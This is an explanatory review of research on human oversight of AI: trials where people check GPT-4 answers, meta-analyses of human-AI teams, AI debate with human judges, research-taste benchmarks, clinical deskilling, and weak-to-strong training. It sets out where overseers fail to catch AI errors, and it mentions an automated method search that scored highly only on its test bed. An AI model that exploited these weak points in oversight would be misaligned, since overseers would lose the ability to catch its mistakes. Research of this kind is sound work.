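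Before talking to the model, half the participants also read arguments it had written for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall difference was not significant. However, those who read the arguments did significantly better when the model was wrong, and not noticeably worse when it was right. Overseers would want this result, although the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and it needs repeating.

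A lack of time or resources could have explained the poor results, so the researchers ran another experiment with more of both. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each and asked for about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also saw a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%.

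The research tended to make people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An answer usually makes several claims, and someone who confirms one of them may become more confident in the conclusion even though another claim is wrong. Participants who received $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern.

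Ten other people did the research without seeing any answer from an AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores were much more spread out, from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Among people who had seen GPT-4's answer but no list, the standard deviation was only four percentage points. If each of them had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about six points. They seem to have got largely the same questions right and wrong, as we'd expect if most of them agreed with GPT-4. Ten people are too few to show that overseers should do their own research before they see an AI's answer, but the idea is easy to test.

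### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Experiments with people and AI can show how often people improve on an AI's work, though most are not about oversight. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an average Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores). The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

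An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), draws on 420 papers and covers generative AI, mostly in newer studies. AI agents found and read the studies and extracted the data, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

| Comparison | Earlier review | Update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

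So AI generally helps people, but people generally don't improve on an AI that is better than they are. Comparing the combination of people and AI with the better of the two is slightly biased against the combination, because even if people and the AI are equally good, luck will make one of them look better in any given experiment. Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, and the results vary widely.

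Oversight also depends on how serious the errors are, which an average score doesn't fully capture. Suppose a pharmacist reviews a thousand prescriptions written by an AI, needlessly changes ten harmless ones and stops one that would have killed the patient. The pharmacist has made the prescriptions less accurate on average, but the review was still worthwhile because it prevented a death.

Dividing the work seems to help. In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Jain and colleagues' raters handled only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence, and the raters and AI together beat the AI alone. Combinations also did better when the AI explained itself, but only when measured against people working alone. This may only mean that people were more willing to follow an AI that was better than they were when it gave explanations.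 Vaccaro and colleagues caution that none of these comparisons establishes a cause.

### Debate with real judges

In theory, a debate between two AIs lets a judge reach a right answer that the judge couldn't find alone. In experiments, the judge usually answers a question about a story that only the debaters can read. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two rounds of argument didn't help people answer such questions, but later results were better. When Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate one another, human judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and AI judges 76%, compared with 48%.

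The judges in these experiments mainly lacked information. They could understand the story, and once a debater showed them the right passage, they could often see what it meant. The experiments show that debate can bring relevant evidence to a judge who hasn't seen it, but we can learn much less from them about whether debate helps a judge who could read all the evidence and still not follow it.

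Comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues to the judge, also makes debate look better than it is. In these experiments, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores only 50%. In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. A judge who always believes an AI that is right 90% of the time scores 90%, which is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which any method of oversight had beaten open consultancy.

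Kenton and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with weak AI models as judges. Debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy. It made the judges more accurate when the AI they were overseeing was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. Debate could still be worth using if errors would do serious harm and somebody can check the disputed answers.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that AI judges answered questions about long texts more accurately when the AI debaters had been trained to win. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy, presumably because no opponent was there to expose misleading arguments.

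Engels and colleagues (2025) varied how capable the judges and debaters were. More capable judges did better, but making the debaters more capable barely changed the results. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions never got harder, which makes the second result less reassuring about weak judges of strong debaters. The more capable judges may also have done better because they already knew more of the answers.

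A debater also has to find the flaw in the other side's argument, and even a debater that is good at the task may not be able to. Sinha and colleagues (2025) asked language models to find an input that would make a subtly wrong program fail. The models often couldn't, even for problems they could solve from scratch. This suggests that checking isn't always easier than producing. Human overseers could therefore still help, if people are better at finding such flaws.

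### Whose taste in research?

The case for a human advantage looks strongest where no test can settle who is right, such as in choosing between research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals.

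The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time. The other models did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too small to explain the 17-point gap between the best model and the researchers.

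It is less clear whether the researchers understood more, because the answer key consists of researchers' opinions. Before discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about, and rose further when they also required a gap of at least two points on the five-point scale. The benchmark therefore covers the cases where experts were most likely to agree. Their agreement may reflect a shared understanding of what makes research work, or just similar training and fashions.

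The models' mistakes suggest that some of their disagreement with researchers was about what to value. Both had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models still gave this a lot of weight. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have scored only about 23% on the other 18. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score this low suggests that the model detected a real difference between the proposals but tended to choose the ones that researchers didn't. This isn't evidence of shallow understanding, but an overseer would still want to know about it, since a model that keeps choosing research its users don't want is a poor choice for planning research.

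A fairer test of understanding would judge models by their results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI ran them, and the model decided what to try next. Sherburn measured how much computing power each model needed to match a human expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to about 4.4.

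AI is therefore ahead of people when an experiment decides the answer, but behind when other people's opinions do. The tasks also test different skills. TasteVal measures skill at solving a given problem, while TASTE is partly about which problems are worth solving, and a model could easily be better at one than the other. *TastyBench* tried using citations as a neutral standard for choosing problems. It found that models were bad at predicting how quickly papers gather citations, but it cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of good research.

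To find out whether people or models judge safety research better, someone would have to carry out both proposals in each pair, without knowing either group's preference, and see which one they learned more from. That would be expensive. For research about the dangers of AI systems that don't exist yet, it may be impossible until it is too late for the results to be useful.

### Doctors who get used to AI

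Most of these experiments last a few hours or weeks, so they can't show what happens to overseers who rely on AI for months. Vaccaro and colleagues say the studies they combined don't establish whether working with AI makes people better or worse at their jobs in the long run.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four medical centres in Poland who had begun using an AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies, but who still did some examinations without it. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. All 19 doctors were experienced, so they had already learned to find adenomas without AI.

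A fall of about a fifth within a few months would be alarming if the AI caused it. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random to the earlier or later period, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. The doctors may also have become less attentive rather than less skilled, which would matter just as much to patients but might be easier to reverse.

Experience seems to partly protect doctors against an AI's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got only 20% right and the most experienced 46%. The difference supports the claim in step 3 of the argument that whoever understands more can catch errors the other misses.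 But the advantage is unreliable, because even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of these images, which they could surely have read better without help.

If experience protects overseers and relying on AI erodes that experience, an organisation's overseers could start out competent and gradually become less so. The organisation might not notice, because the AI would be right in most cases and the results would look good.

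### Overseers with no advantage left

In nearly all these experiments, the overseers had an advantage over the AI. The kind of advantage determines how far each result applies to people overseeing an AI that is better than they are in every respect.

| Experiment | What the overseers could contribute | Would it help against an AI better in every respect? |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Bowman and colleagues) | Facts that the model didn't know | No, because the AI would know them too |
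| Timed reading (Bowman and colleagues) | Judgement about which of the model's claims to check against the story | Only where a quotation settles the question |
| Law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | Very little knowledge, but they could cross-examine the model or search the web | This is the closest test with people, and they did no better than the model |
| Debates about a hidden story | Ordinary reading ability, once they saw the right passage | Only if the debate can be reduced to points that the judge understands |
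| Research proposals (Baig and colleagues) | Preferences like those that set the answer key | Unknown, because the test can't reward a model for judging better than the experts |

*Weak-to-strong training* comes closer to the situation in the table's last column, because a weaker AI takes the overseer's place. The weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The researchers then compare three scores: the weak teacher's, the strong student's, and the score the student would have reached by training on correct labels. The share of the gap that the student recovers is

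(student − teacher) / (student with correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the student with correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

A strong student model could outperform its only teacher because it has already learned a great deal from its earlier training, and the teacher's labels may only need to show it which task to do. Similarly, a native French speaker can work out from a few flawed examples how a tourist with poor French wants a letter corrected, and do it better than the examples. This works as long as the student doesn't learn to imitate the teacher's mistakes. It can easily learn a consistent mistake, such as always approving a confident answer, but scattered mistakes are hard to imitate.

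Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the older GPT-2. With their best method, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, far better than its teacher but not as well as it could have. The teacher didn't need to understand more than the student for this to work.

In 2026, Anthropic had Claude agents search for better methods of weak-to-strong training. Their method recovered 97% of the gap on a test bed, but the gain didn't carry over when Anthropic tried it in production. A search that keeps whatever scores best is likely to find some methods that work only on the test bed, so a near-perfect score there is weaker evidence than it looks.

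Measuring the share recovered also requires correct labels, which are easy to get when people can still grade the "strong" model. If an AI surpassed everyone at a task with no independent way to check the answers, its developers could still train it on a weaker overseer's labels, but they would have no direct way to find out whether it had learned the task or the overseer's mistakes.
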